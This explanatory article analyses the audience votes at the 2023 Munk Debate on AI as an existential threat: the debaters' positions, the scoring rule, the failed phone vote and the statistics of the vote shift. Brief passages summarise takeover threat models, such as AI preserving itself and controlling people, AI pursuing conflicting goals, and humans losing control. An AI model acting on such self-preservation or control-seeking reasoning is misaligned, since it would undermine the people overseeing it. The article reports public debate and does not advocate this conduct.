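# The audience votes at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI as an existential threat

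## The debate and how the series names a winner

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and the audience voted on it before and after the debate. About two-thirds of the voters backed the motion both times, but support fell by about three percentage points between the two votes, so the organisers named the side against the motion the winner. Someone who hears only who won could easily think that most of the audience had rejected the motion.

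Peter Munk, the founder of the mining company Barrick Gold, started the Munk Debates in 2008 with Rudyard Griffiths, who chairs the series and moderates most of the debates. The Aurea Foundation, a charity Munk set up with his wife Melanie, pays for the series. The debates happen twice a year, as The Varsity (2022), a University of Toronto student newspaper, reports, and anyone can buy a ticket. The AI debate sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Its voters had therefore chosen to spend an evening on the subject and were not a sample drawn from Toronto or Canada.

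### The motion and the four debaters

Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion (the Pro side). Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, teaches at the Université de Montréal and founded the research institute Mila. Tegmark is an MIT physicist and machine-learning researcher and the president of the Future of Life Institute. He and Elon Musk had led a public call that spring for a moratorium on training large AI models. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion (the Con side). LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Mitchell studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute. Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton.

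Griffiths interviewed all four debaters before the debate, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet where he was executive director, published the transcripts. Bengio's main claim was that once many people can use machines smarter than humans, someone will almost certainly give them instructions, out of malice or misunderstanding, that lead to a major catastrophe. He added that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, and therefore to control its surroundings, including people.

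Tegmark described three ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals, or a person might order an obedient AI to kill. Companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to machines might also outcompete those that do not, until people have no control and are no longer needed.

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to making turbojets safe. Nobody could have done that in 1930, before turbojets existed, he argued, and nobody has yet invented the design that will reach human-level AI. He said engineers would build such systems step by step and give them no drive to dominate, but would not build them if they could not make them safe. Mitchell focused more on current systems, which she said have no desires or agency. She did expect harms such as disinformation and bias, but said they would fall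 well short of ending civilisation because societies and their institutions have layers that absorb shocks. She also thought that talk of extinction was itself harmful because it distorts how people think about AI and puts its benefits at risk.

The two sides were closer on some points than the motion suggests. Griffiths asked each debater which opposing argument deserved the most credence. Mitchell picked the scenario of a malicious user, which she called the only plausible one, though she doubted that AI adds a special danger beyond what such people can already do. LeCun conceded that current chatbots are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up were enough to reach human-level intelligence. He did not believe it was, and he expected developers to abandon their design within five years.

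The debate therefore depended heavily on the meaning of "existential". When Griffiths put the question to Tegmark, Griffiths took it to mean either the end of human civilisation or a setback from which civilisation could never recover its previous course. He gave Mitchell much the same definition and told her that the organisers had set the bar high on purpose. She answered with a narrower one, something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity". The difference matters for Tegmark's third route, because a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control might well meet Griffiths's definition but would not meet Mitchell's. At the debate itself, Griffiths also introduced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary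 of the recording, places this after the rebuttals, so the audience had already cast its first vote.

The motion also gives no probability or date. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023), a viewer who openly sided with Tegmark and Bengio, reports that Tegmark put the risk above 10 per cent, while LeCun thought it about as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. On timing, Bengio told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years off. Mitchell said that nobody could describe AI 500 years from now, and argued from what systems can do today. Two voters with the same forecast, such as a 2 per cent risk, could therefore have voted in good faith on opposite sides, depending on how large and how near they thought a risk must be to count as a "threat".

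### From the first vote to the winner

At the start of the evening, audience members scanned a code with their phones and voted for or against the motion (the pre-debate vote). Griffiths then asked them whether they might change their minds depending on what they heard (the openness question). Each debater gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Griffiths then called the post-debate vote, which the organisers had to complete by email.

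Other debates in the series have followed the same order. Eichenbaum (2022), in *A review of the "Munk Debates"*, described a debate on the war in Ukraine in May 2022, at which an audience of about 2,000 voted by phone. Before the first speaker began, about 65 per cent agreed with the motion, and over 70 per cent then said they were open to changing their minds. The rule predates phone voting. At a 2013 debate, the organisers polled people before the doors opened and handed out "yes" and "no" stickers (The Federalist, 2013).

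The organisers compare the two votes on the motion, and the side whose share has grown wins, whatever the size of that share. The openness question does not count towards the result. If neither side's share has grown, the debate is a draw, as it was in November 2018. HuffPost Canada (2018) reported a final vote of 28 per cent for the motion and 72 per cent against, unchanged from the start, after an operator had mistakenly shown the hall the openness result.

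In a hypothetical audience of 100 in which everyone votes both times, 60 people support the motion before the debate and 40 oppose it. On the openness question, 75 say they might change their minds. Afterwards, 55 support the motion and 45 oppose it. The Con side wins because it gained five points, although most of the audience still disagrees with it. The answers to the openness question don't affect the result. The totals show only the net change, so the result is the same whether five people switched from Pro to Con or 15 did and ten switched the other way. If ten people had switched each way, the totals would have stayed at 60 and 40 and the organisers would have declared a draw.

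Sides have won from much further behind. In September 2016 the motion was that Donald Trump could make America great again. Munk Debates' *U.S. Election Debate* gives 14 per cent for and 83 per cent against before the debate, and 20 to 80 after it, with the verdict "Swing: 6% (Pro team win)". The swing is the change in the share voting for the motion. Because the first pair of figures adds up to only 97, the Pro side gained six points while the Con side lost three, and the published swing matches the Pro side's gain. The swing is negative when the motion's share falls, as in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), which gives the result as "Swing: -3% (Con team win)".

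### Share, gap and growth

People who report these results calculate the change in different ways. In the invented audience, the motion's share fell from 60 to 55 per cent, a swing of five points. Another method uses the Pro side's lead, which shrank from 20 points to ten, a change of ten. Whenever everyone votes for or against, the second number is double the first. If the motion's share goes from *p* to *q* per cent, the Pro side's lead goes from 2*p* − 100 to 2*q* − 100, a change of 2(*q* − *p*). A third method divides the winners' gain by the share they started with. The Con side's 45 votes are 12.5 per cent more than its original 40. All three figures describe the same five-person change, and a news report may give any of them as a percentage.

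The November 2022 debate on the motion "don't trust mainstream media" seems to have caused this kind of confusion. The Hub reported that support rose from 48 to 67 per cent, and Munk Debates' *Mainstream Media Debate* (2022) gives a swing of 19 per cent. But The Blaze's *Don't trust mainstream media* credited the winners with "a vote gain of 39%", and Hot Air's *The Munk Debate* also reported a shift of 39 per cent.

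The 39 per cent figure may be the change in the gap between the two sides. The Pro side went from four points behind to 34 ahead, a change of 38 points, and rounding could explain the one-point difference. If the Pro share actually rose by 19.3 points, the rise would round to 19, but the gap would change by 38.6, which rounds to 39. The figure could also be the relative growth in the Pro share, which fits about equally well, since 19 divided by 48 is 39.6 per cent, or 39 if the decimals are dropped. Neither outlet showed its arithmetic, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Hot Air probably did not calculate the figure itself, because the same article used the change in share for a 2018 debate on political correctness, reporting a shift of 6 per cent when the Con side's lead grew from 28 points to 40.

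The organisers' practice the following June is evidence against both explanations, at least for that later debate. A commenter under von Wendt's post copied out the organisers' first published result for the AI debate, in which the Con side won by a "4% gain", and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also reported that the Con side gained 4 per cent of the vote. That figure is closer to the three-point change in share than to the six-point change in the gap or the Con side's growth of about 9 per cent.

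| Debate | Motion's share, before and after | Change in share | Change in gap | Growth of the winners' vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men are obsolete, 2013 | 16 to 44 | 28 | 56 | 175% |
| Political correctness, 2018 | 36 to 30 | 6 | 12 | 9% |
| Mainstream media, 2022 | 48 to 67 | 19 | 38 | 40% |
| AI, 2023 | 67 to 64 | 3 | 6 | 9% |

The 2013 debate on whether men are obsolete had a larger vote swing than the 2022 debate on all three measures. The Varsity nevertheless called the 2022 result the largest vote gain ever recorded at a Munk Debate, and the organisers, in *Munk Dialogue with Matt Taibbi*, call it the biggest voter swing in their history. The Federalist reported that the 2013 audience opposed the motion by 84 to 16 before the debate and by 56 to 44 afterwards, and that the Pro side, still in the minority, won "for changing the most minds". Its writer, who was in the hall, suspected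 that most of the shift happened because one debater had changed the resolution.

### Three points among 33 debates

The swing in the AI debate, measured as the change in the motion's share of the vote, was small but quite ordinary for the series. The 33 scored debates held between May 2008 and November 2026 had swings from 0 to 28 points, with a median of 6. Fourteen of them, including the AI debate, had swings of three points or less.

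| Swing in points | Number of debates |
|---|---|
| 0 (draw) | 2 |
| 1 to 3 | 12 |
| 4 to 9 | 8 |
| 10 to 19 | 8 |
| 20 to 28 | 3 |

These figures match the organisers' own results pages for all seven debates checked. The seven were the debates on Trump, the media and AI, plus four others: 28 points in Munk Debates' *Gender in the 21st Century Debate*, 22 in its *Global Refugee Crisis Debate*, 16 in its *Russia-Ukraine War Debate* (2022) and 1 in its *Foreign Wars Debate*. Two of the 33 results, from November 2018 and May 2019, are corrections of a wrong first count.

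Twelve debates had a smaller swing than the AI debate, 19 had a larger one, and one, an October 2017 debate on Trump and American democracy, had the same. The debates just before and after it had much larger swings, with 19 points at the media debate seven months earlier and 14 at a debate on liberalism in November 2023. A win for the Con side, which argues against the motion, was not unusual. Con has won 20 debates and the side in favour 11, and among debates decided by three points or less, Con leads by eight wins to four.

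The Con side won on a shift of three percentage points. That would be a net change of only 60 voters if 2,000 people voted both times, which is about the audience Eichenbaum reported for the same hall a year earlier.

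## The vote counts and how they were collected

The three-point shift is the difference between a vote the organisers collected by phone in the hall and one they collected by email after the phone system failed. They never seem to have said how many people voted either time. One viewer saw a different final result, in which support for the motion had fallen twice as far.

### The figures and their sources

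| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 67 to 33 | Pre-debate vote, for and against | Announcement in the hall (Video Highlight, von Wendt); results page, as a commenter copied it |
| 92% | Voters who might change their minds | Announcement in the hall (Video Highlight, von Wendt) |
| 61 to 39 | Post-debate vote, first version | von Wendt only |
| 64 to 36 | Post-debate vote, official result | Results page, as a commenter copied it |
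| 4% gain for Con | Size of the win, first version | The same commenter; Global Nerdy |
| Swing of −3% | Size of the win, current version | The organisers' results page (Munk Debates) |

The pre-debate figures are the best documented. According to Video Highlight, Griffiths announced 67 to 33 as a preliminary result before Tegmark's opening statement, while the organisers were still tallying the openness question. He announced the 92 per cent figure before the next speaker began. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the same numbers from the recording and adds that Griffiths called 92 per cent extraordinary and possibly a record. The organisers later published 67 to 33 as the final pre-debate result, so either the last votes made no visible difference or the organisers kept the preliminary figure.

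The evidence for 61 to 39 is much weaker. Von Wendt saw it after skipping to the end of the video, and no other source repeats it. Video Highlight's account of the closing minutes has no final percentages and ends with Griffiths calling the debate a draw for now. He could not have announced a final result, because the organisers had not yet sent out the email ballots. The possible explanations for the figure are all guesses. If it was in the video, someone must have added it afterwards, perhaps from an early count of the emailed votes. There was also more than one copy of the video. Global Nerdy found it locked on one page and free on another, and linked to a third copy on YouTube. The figure could also be an arithmetic mistake, since the gap between the two sides shrank by six points, from 34 to 28, and 67 minus six is 61.

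The official result of 64 to 36 is also second-hand, because a commenter copied the percentages from the organisers' page. However, the organisers' own statements offer some support for it. Their results page now gives a swing of −3 per cent, which fits a fall from 67 to 64 but not to 61. On 28 June, six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) also posted a link to an article in The Hub with the comment that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, a figure that can only be the net change.

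The 4 per cent gain that the organisers first published was public at about the same time, and rounding could explain the difference. A published 67 per cent can stand for anything from 66.5 to just under 67.5, and 64 per cent for 63.5 to just under 64.5, so the true fall could have been between just over 2 points and just under 4.

Rounding could produce both a 4-point and a 3-point swing from the same votes. If the motion's share fell from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent, for example, the organisers would have published 67 and 64, and the exact change of 3.8 points would have rounded to 4. Anyone who later calculated the swing from the published totals would have got 3. The commenter also suspected rounding. If rounding is the explanation, the true change was between 3.5 and 4 points, and the current figure of 3 slightly understates Con's win. The organisers may instead have added late ballots and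 recalculated.

### The failed phone vote and the email ballot

Video Highlight reports that Griffiths asked people to keep the voting page open throughout the debate and to avoid the hall's Wi-Fi, which so many phones might overload. He repeated the Wi-Fi advice when he called the post-debate vote, but soon told the audience that the vote might not be working and that nobody had managed to use the application. Someone who was in the hall later wrote that the voting page would not load.

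Griffiths then reminded the audience of the 67 per cent and asked those in favour of the motion to raise their hands. Nobody seems to have counted the whole room. Von Wendt counted the hands visible in the video, among the people behind the stage, and found almost a tie. He also took Griffiths's remarks to mean there was no clear majority elsewhere in the hall, and thought the real shift might have been larger than the one he saw in the video.

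The show of hands behind the stage is weak evidence. If the people seated there had started out like the rest of the audience, a tie would mean that support had dropped by about 17 points, which only a handful of debates in the series have matched. It is at least as likely that they were never typical of the audience, or that some didn't bother to raise their hands at the end of a long evening. A show of hands is also public, whereas people had voted privately on their phones.

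Griffiths finally announced that everyone who had bought a ticket would receive a ballot by email within 24 hours and that the organisers would post the result on their website. This changed who could vote, since the pre-debate vote had been open to anyone in the hall with a working phone. Someone who came on a friend's ticket may not have received a ballot, and a buyer who stayed at home may have received one. The organisers have not explained how they handled such cases. People who voted by email also had time to discuss the debate or read about it first, so their answers may reflect more than what they heard in the hall.

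Judging by the size of the hall, up to about 3,000 people could have voted before the debate. The AI debate sold out, and Now Toronto reported attendance of about 3,000 at a 2018 debate in the same hall, though Eichenbaum reported 2,000 for 2022. Fewer people probably voted by email, because they had to open a message and reply after going home. The email vote could have included most of the original voters or only a few hundred of them.

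### How non-response could produce the whole shift

Non-response occurs when people vote before the debate but not after it. This can change the percentages even when nobody changes their mind, but only if supporters and opponents of the motion drop out at different rates.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people vote before the debate and none of them change their opinion. Afterwards, 40 per cent of the Pro voters and 45.7 per cent of the Con voters return the email ballot.

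| | For the motion | Against | Motion's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-debate vote | 670 | 330 | 67% |
| Share who vote again | 40% | 45.7% | |
| Post-debate vote | 268 | 151 | 64% |

This example matches the official result to the percentage point. If Con voters had replied at the same 40 per cent rate as Pro voters, they would have returned 132 ballots, and the debate would have been a draw. Con wins in this example because of 19 extra emails from people who had opposed the motion all along.

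The example works at other levels of turnout too, because only the ratio between the two sides' turnout matters. If the motion's share goes from *p* to *q* and nobody changes their mind, Con turnout divided by Pro turnout must equal

[(1 − *q*) / *q*] ÷ [(1 − *p*) / *p*].

With *p* = 0.67 and *q* = 0.64, this comes to 0.5625 ÷ 0.4925, or about 1.14. Con voters must therefore be about 14 per cent more likely than Pro voters to vote again. For example, 22.8 per cent of Con voters and 20 per cent of Pro voters might do so, or 45.7 per cent and 40 per cent. Because the published shares are rounded, the true difference could be from 9 to 19 per cent. The unofficial result of 61 to 39 would need a difference of about 30 per cent.

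Even if every Con voter had replied, about 83 of the 1,000 original voters, all of them Pro, would have had to drop out to bring support for the motion down to 64 per cent through non-response alone. Non-response therefore could not explain the whole shift if more than about 92 per cent of the original voters took part again, but an email ballot is unlikely to have had such a high response rate.

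Non-response could also have hidden a larger shift. Suppose the debate moved 60 of the 1,000 voters from Pro to Con, leaving 610 for the motion and 390 against. If 45.5 per cent of the Pro side and 40 per cent of the Con side then replied, the motion would again get 64 per cent, and a fall of six points would look like a fall of three. The debate could even have helped the Pro side. If support had risen to 700 out of 1,000, but Con voters were about 31 per cent more likely to reply, the published result would still have been 64 to 36.

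It is hard to guess which side was keener to reply. Con voters may have wanted to register their disagreement with the majority Griffiths had announced from the stage, or Pro voters may have cared more because they thought the danger was real. If the organisers' records link each person's two votes, the organisers could check how the people who replied by email had voted before the debate. If far more than a third of them had started on the Con side, non-response would explain much of the shift.

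### Why a margin of error fits poorly

Von Wendt thought that the difference could well be a random error, and the commenter who copied out the result wondered whether it was within the margin of error. The usual calculation does seem to support them. For two separate random samples of *n* people, the 95 per cent margin of error on the change between them is

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*].

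With 1,000 voters each time and shares of 67 and 64 per cent, the margin of error for the change is about 4.2 points, so a three-point change could easily be due to chance.

But this formula measures the sampling error that arises when a pollster picks people at random from a larger population. The people in this audience had bought tickets, and those who voted again chose to answer an email. If everyone in the hall had voted both times, the result for that audience would have had no sampling error. The formula is also meant for comparing two separate groups, but many of the email voters had presumably voted in the hall as well. Most people's answers don't change much over an evening, so chance usually has less effect when the same people are compared with themselves than when two separate groups are compared.

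A margin of error would make more sense if the email voters were a random sample of the people who had voted in the hall. If 420 of 1,000 original voters had replied at random, their result would estimate what all 1,000 thought after the debate with a margin of about 3.5 points, so a three-point change could still be due to chance. But this calculation assumes that people's opinions were unrelated to whether they replied, and nothing about the email ballot supports that assumption.

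More voters would not correct for unequal turnout. With 3,000 random voters in each poll, the usual margin of error would shrink to about 2.4 points, and a three-point change would look statistically significant. But if Con voters were 14 per cent more likely than Pro voters to reply to the second poll, support for the motion would still fall from 67 to 64 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Because the margin of error does not include this effect, unequal turnout is a more serious reason to doubt the 2023 result than sampling error.

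### The wrong result in 2018

The organisers had had problems with electronic voting before. In November 2018 Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the conservative commentator David Frum debated whether the future of Western politics was populist rather than liberal. At the end the screens showed 57 per cent for the motion and 43 per cent against, so Bannon appeared to have won. iNFOnews reported that only 28 per cent had supported the motion at the start, so this would have been a swing of 29 points, one more than the series record from 2013.

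The figure shown by mistake was the 57 per cent of the audience who had said before the debate that they might change their minds. Griffiths told HuffPost Canada that it was the first time the organisers had used real-time electronic voting instead of paper ballots, and he blamed "behind-the-scenes confusion". The corrected vote was 28 to 72, the same as at the start, but because the figures were rounded, support could still have moved by almost a full point in either direction.

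Some people in the audience and online immediately doubted the result. The journalist Steve Paikin wrote that there was "no way" Frum had lost 30 per cent of the votes in the hall. According to HuffPost Canada, the organisers posted the correct numbers within minutes of the event ending and emailed their 50,000 members. The notice in Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate* (2018) refers to an error "last night", so at least that version must have been written the next day. By then the wrong result had spread. Global News' *Chanting protesters delay Toronto debate involving ex-Trump strategist Steve Bannon* (2018) carries an editor's note saying that an earlier version had reported 57 to 43 because the organisers displayed the wrong numbers.

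Griffiths also pointed to a poll on the organisers' website, in which 88 per cent of online viewers said that their opinions had not changed. This only weakly supports the corrected count, because the online viewers were a different group and the other 12 per cent could all have moved in the same direction. The organisers' records of the votes in the hall are better evidence. Griffiths said that none of the data had been lost, and promised a detailed review so that the live system would show the right results in future.

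The same kind of mix-up cannot explain the 61 to 39 figure in 2023, because the answers to that year's openness question were 92 to 8. The 2023 failure was also harder to repair. In 2018 the audience had finished voting and the organisers only had to replace the wrong slide, but in 2023 the organisers had no completed vote from the hall and had to ask people again after the audience had gone home.

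## How organisers, debaters and commentators read the result

Within about a week, the organisers said both that Con had won and that most of the audience still saw AI as an existential threat. Some viewers thought instead that the final vote was too flawed to show much.

### The organisers and the press

Con clearly won under the series' own rule, and Munk Debates records that win on its results page. But its 28 June news item leads with the majority view, repeating The Hub's headline that AI poses an existential threat according to the debate's crowd, "although a few were persuaded otherwise". Neither the headline nor the sentence under it mentions a winner, so someone who saw only that item could easily think Pro had won.

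Griffiths was The Hub's executive director, so its account is not an independent check on the organisers' count, though he may have had no part in the headline. The word "persuaded" implies that the debate caused the shift, which is doubtful because the organisers had to collect the second vote by email.

Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reported both a clear Pro majority and a Con win in the same sentence. Large Canadian and international outlets seem to have given the result little or no coverage, although some had reported the wrong count from the Bannon debate in 2018. Most of the interpretation came from blogs, podcasts and forums, and from people who already had firm opinions about AI risk.

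### What the debaters said

The four debaters seem to have said very little publicly about the vote. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute reported the opening vote of 67 per cent in its newsletter.

Bengio replied from his own forum account to von Wendt's post, whose title asks whether Bengio and Tegmark had lost. He thanked von Wendt for a "very good summary and interesting analysis", then corrected a figure. Von Wendt had listed 10 to 50 per cent as Bengio's estimate of existential risk, but Bengio said it was the probability of superhuman AI. He had got it from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers in reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. He added that he had only recently begun writing about the subject. He did not mention the audience vote, and his thanks are too general to count as agreement that his side had lost.

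### Von Wendt's account of a defeat

Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He thought they had two decades of research on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) to draw on, and he had not taken their opponents very seriously. The 61 per cent he saw at the end of the video was an "unpleasant surprise". He accepted that the difference might be random, but for the rest of the post he assumed that his side had been less convincing than he had hoped, so that others could learn from it.

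His main guess, which he called highly speculative, was that Mitchell had made LeCun look moderate. Mitchell dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. LeCun accepted that superintelligent AI was possible and could be dangerous, but said nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. Undecided audience members may have seen his position as the middle ground and sided with him. Mitchell also did most of the attacking, which left LeCun free to stay polite. Bengio and Tegmark held almost identical views, so neither could make the other look moderate.

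The vote can't test this guess, because nobody voted on individual debaters. Even if it is right, the people LeCun won over may not have become much less worried. Someone who takes his position still believes that advanced AI would be dangerous if engineers built it badly. According to the forum post *Munk debate on AI*, Bengio made a similar point on stage when he told LeCun that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must believe there is a problem.

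Von Wendt also thought that Con had benefited from familiar rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always been afraid of new technology, and that Pro's arguments were harder for newcomers to follow. Another reader objected that Tegmark had used a rule of thumb too when he described weapons growing deadlier from sticks to guns to bombs.

Von Wendt's lessons were mostly about preparation. He wanted debaters to explain why the rules of thumb don't apply to AI, and to start from a clear framework. The framework would include the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. It would also include instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, which help with almost any other goal. He also advised politeness, and suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for very bleak forecasts about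 AI.

Those last two pieces of advice may conflict. One reader warned that Yudkowsky's rhetoric would make him come across as an extremist, whatever position he took. Another thought he would be a terrible choice and proposed the computer scientist Stuart Russell instead. Von Wendt believed that Mitchell's dismissiveness had probably hurt her own reputation while helping LeCun. If so, a partner who played the same role for Pro would presumably hurt their own reputation too. A commenter doubted that Mitchell's reputation had suffered, since most people take confidence as a good sign.

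### How other viewers judged the debaters

Viewers disagreed widely about who had argued well. A sceptic of AI doom who replied to von Wendt thought Bengio was the best of the four because he stayed calm, admitted his uncertainty and focused on people misusing AI. The sceptic thought Tegmark was quite bad because he relied too much on speculation and authority, and kept asking his opponents for probabilities, which the sceptic expected would annoy outsiders. In the sceptic's view, LeCun did better than expected but may have misled the audience by not making clear that his plan for controllable AI was speculative.

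Another viewer told von Wendt that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, and took his post as a sign that the forum was an echo chamber. This viewer still moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because the Con side had only made points the viewer already knew and agreed with. People can shift towards the side they thought argued less well, which is a reason not to treat the swing as a measure of debating skill.

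Some critics who disagreed about AI risk shared the complaint that Pro had not adequately explained how AI could cause a disaster. On the machine-learning podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster strongly agreed with Mitchell and said that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism by which AI could cause extinction. A reader replying to *Munk AI debate* (2023), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, thought good research on the danger existed but was frustrated that Bengio and Tegmark had presented a vague version of it, when the audience needed to hear step by step how a disaster would happen.

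This agreement makes it more believable that Pro's case gave little detail. But it is weak evidence about why votes moved, because people who discuss AI risk on podcasts and forums may want much more detail than a general audience does.

### Whether keeping the majority was enough

One reader replied to von Wendt that both sides could claim victory, Pro because people still agreed with it and Con because it had changed more minds. The reader didn't find it useful to see such debates in terms of winning and losing, and thought it mattered more that existential risk from AI had become a normal subject for public debate.

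Von Wendt set a harder test for his own side, comparing the debate to telling people that their building is on fire and they must leave. If a discussion follows and even a few decide to stay, he argued, you have lost. On this view, the exact size of the shift hardly matters, because Pro needed to make many more people worried and did not. He added that the outcome was not necessarily bad, since his side could learn from it.

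The comparison fairly describes what Pro wanted, but it assumes there is a fire, which is what the two sides were debating. It also suits an evacuation better than politics, because everyone has to leave a burning building but a two-thirds majority may be enough to pass a law. Con could also fail this kind of test. Mitchell had told Griffiths that talk of extinction was itself harmful, and nearly two-thirds of the final votes still backed the motion.

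Someone who had been in the hall supported the third reading, that the vote is too flawed to use. This person expected that far fewer people had voted at the end than at the beginning, and that those who did might not be representative, so they would not give the final vote much weight. Von Wendt agreed that the result was inconclusive, though he still thought the debate could have gone better for his side. Another commenter under his post suggested that the least decided voters might have chosen almost at random.

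These doubts do much more damage to the claim that Con won than to the claim that Pro kept its majority. If the audience had been evenly split, Pro voters would have had to be about 78 per cent more likely than Con voters to answer the email to produce the published 64 to 36. That is possible, but it is much larger than the 14 per cent difference in response rates that could explain Con's whole gain. The first vote also showed a large Pro majority, and it didn't depend on the email ballot.

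One commenter wondered whether the opening 67 per cent reflected only a general feeling that new technology is scary and needs regulation, in which case a motion about gene editing or nanotechnology might have got about the same support. Von Wendt thought the 92 per cent who were open to changing their minds supported this. But if opinions were that weakly held, one might expect the debate to have moved the total by more than three points, unless many switches cancelled out.

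### What the voters were answering

Byrnes, who agreed with the motion, thought the two sides had often talked past each other. LeCun suggested there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this to city-wide fires, which are rare because fire departments and fire codes prevent them. An outsider can say such fires are not a big problem and a fire chief can call them extremely serious, even though they agree on the facts.

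He also complained that the debaters kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentions neither. He pointed out that a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in a hundred years would still be an existential threat.

All four debaters also strayed into arguing about policy. Byrnes considered the risk very large but weakly opposed a proposed ban on large training runs, just as someone can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting Prohibition back. Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes thought she was assuming the motion was false, because a substantial chance of extinction would deserve attention whatever other problems exist. A reader objected that public attention is limited, so setting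 priorities is a legitimate concern.

Byrnes was writing about the arguments, but his criticism also affects what the vote means. A voter could have arrived believing that AI had a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation this century, and voted for the motion. If the debate then convinced her that language models were a dead end and that a moratorium would be a mistake, she might have felt closer to LeCun and voted against, while still believing the chance was 5 per cent. The organisers would have counted her as having changed her mind about the existential threat. Nobody knows how many voters were like her, and others could have moved the opposite way for equally indirect reasons.

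The debaters disagreed about how large a risk the motion required. *Munk debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling the risk negligible. Both could be right, because a risk can be negligible without being zero, such as the asteroid risk LeCun used as a comparison, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million by von Wendt's account. Over a third of the final votes went to Con, so many voters must have required a larger risk than Tegmark did, unless they thought the risk was zero.

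David Krueger, an AI researcher, advised the Pro side in future debates to explain at the start that it only has to clear a low bar, and to warn the audience about the counterarguments they will hear. This could well win votes, but a majority for "not zero" would be weak evidence of how worried people are. *Munk debate on AI* proposes different motions, such as slowing down AI research for the sake of humanity. A vote on that motion would measure support for a policy, which Byrnes wanted to keep separate from beliefs about the risk, but voters would at least have a clearer idea of what they were voting for.

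The two vote totals could miss much of what an audience member thought. Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, wrote the next morning in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that he had been firmly on the Con side before the debate and still was. If he voted both times, the organisers would have recorded no change. Yet he found none of the four debaters convincing, and nobody on stage had given his reasons. For example, he argued that a patient superintelligence would have little to gain from a war with humans and would rather keep its options open. He allowed that it might control people by other means, probably without their noticing. That might count as existential under Griffiths's definition, so Gans could have been on the Pro side if he had read the motion that way. He also wrote that LeCun had made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to fix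 AI's problems, although his worries were about the shorter term.

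## What a before-and-after vote can show about persuasion

Suppose everyone who voted before the AI debate had also voted after it, and support for the motion had fallen from exactly 67 per cent to exactly 64. The fall would be a real change in that audience's votes, but nobody could tell from the totals how many people had changed sides or whether the debate was the reason.

### Net change and gross switching

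Munk Debates wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, which is the smallest number that fits the totals. It is right only if nobody moved from Con to Pro. In an audience of 100, as many as 69 people could have switched sides (all 33 Con voters and 36 of the 67 Pro voters), and support for the motion would still have ended at 64 per cent.

The true share of the audience that changed sides was surely nowhere near 69 per cent, but at some debates many people switch in each direction and cancel each other out. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* describes a debate on whether Western democracy was threatening suicide, held by the American series formerly called Intelligence Squared US. Eight per cent of the audience moved from For to Against, and another 8 per cent moved the other way. The For side won only because the undecided share fell from 28 to 6 per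 cent and most of those votes went to For. If 8 per cent of the AI debate's audience had moved from Con to Pro, 11 per cent must have moved from Pro to Con, and 19 per cent would have changed sides.

The organisers could clear this up by publishing four numbers, one for each combination of first and second vote. After a debate in another series, a reader of the economics site Econlib (2020) asked for this kind of table and the number of voters.

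### Why a majority has more people to lose

One reader told von Wendt that debate audiences usually seem to move against the majority, and suggested that this is because the minority side has more people to win over. If twice as many people agree with a motion as disagree, and 10 per cent of each group changes its mind, support falls from 66.6 to 63.3 per cent, which is close to what happened in Toronto.

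With the actual starting figures, 9 per cent is enough. The Pro side loses about six of its 67 voters and gains about three of the Con side's 33, which leaves it with 64. More generally, if the motion starts on *p* per cent, a fraction *a* of Pro voters switch and a fraction *b* of Con voters switch, the change in the motion's share is

(100 − *p*)*b* − *pa*.

The Pro side can persuade a larger share of its opponents than the Con side does and still lose. If 10 per cent of Con voters and 9.4 per cent of Pro voters switch, the Pro side gains 3.3 points and loses 6.3, so its support again ends at 64 per cent. Because the Pro side started with 67 per cent of the vote and the Con side with 33, the Pro side would have had to convert its opponents at about 2.03 times the Con side's rate to draw.

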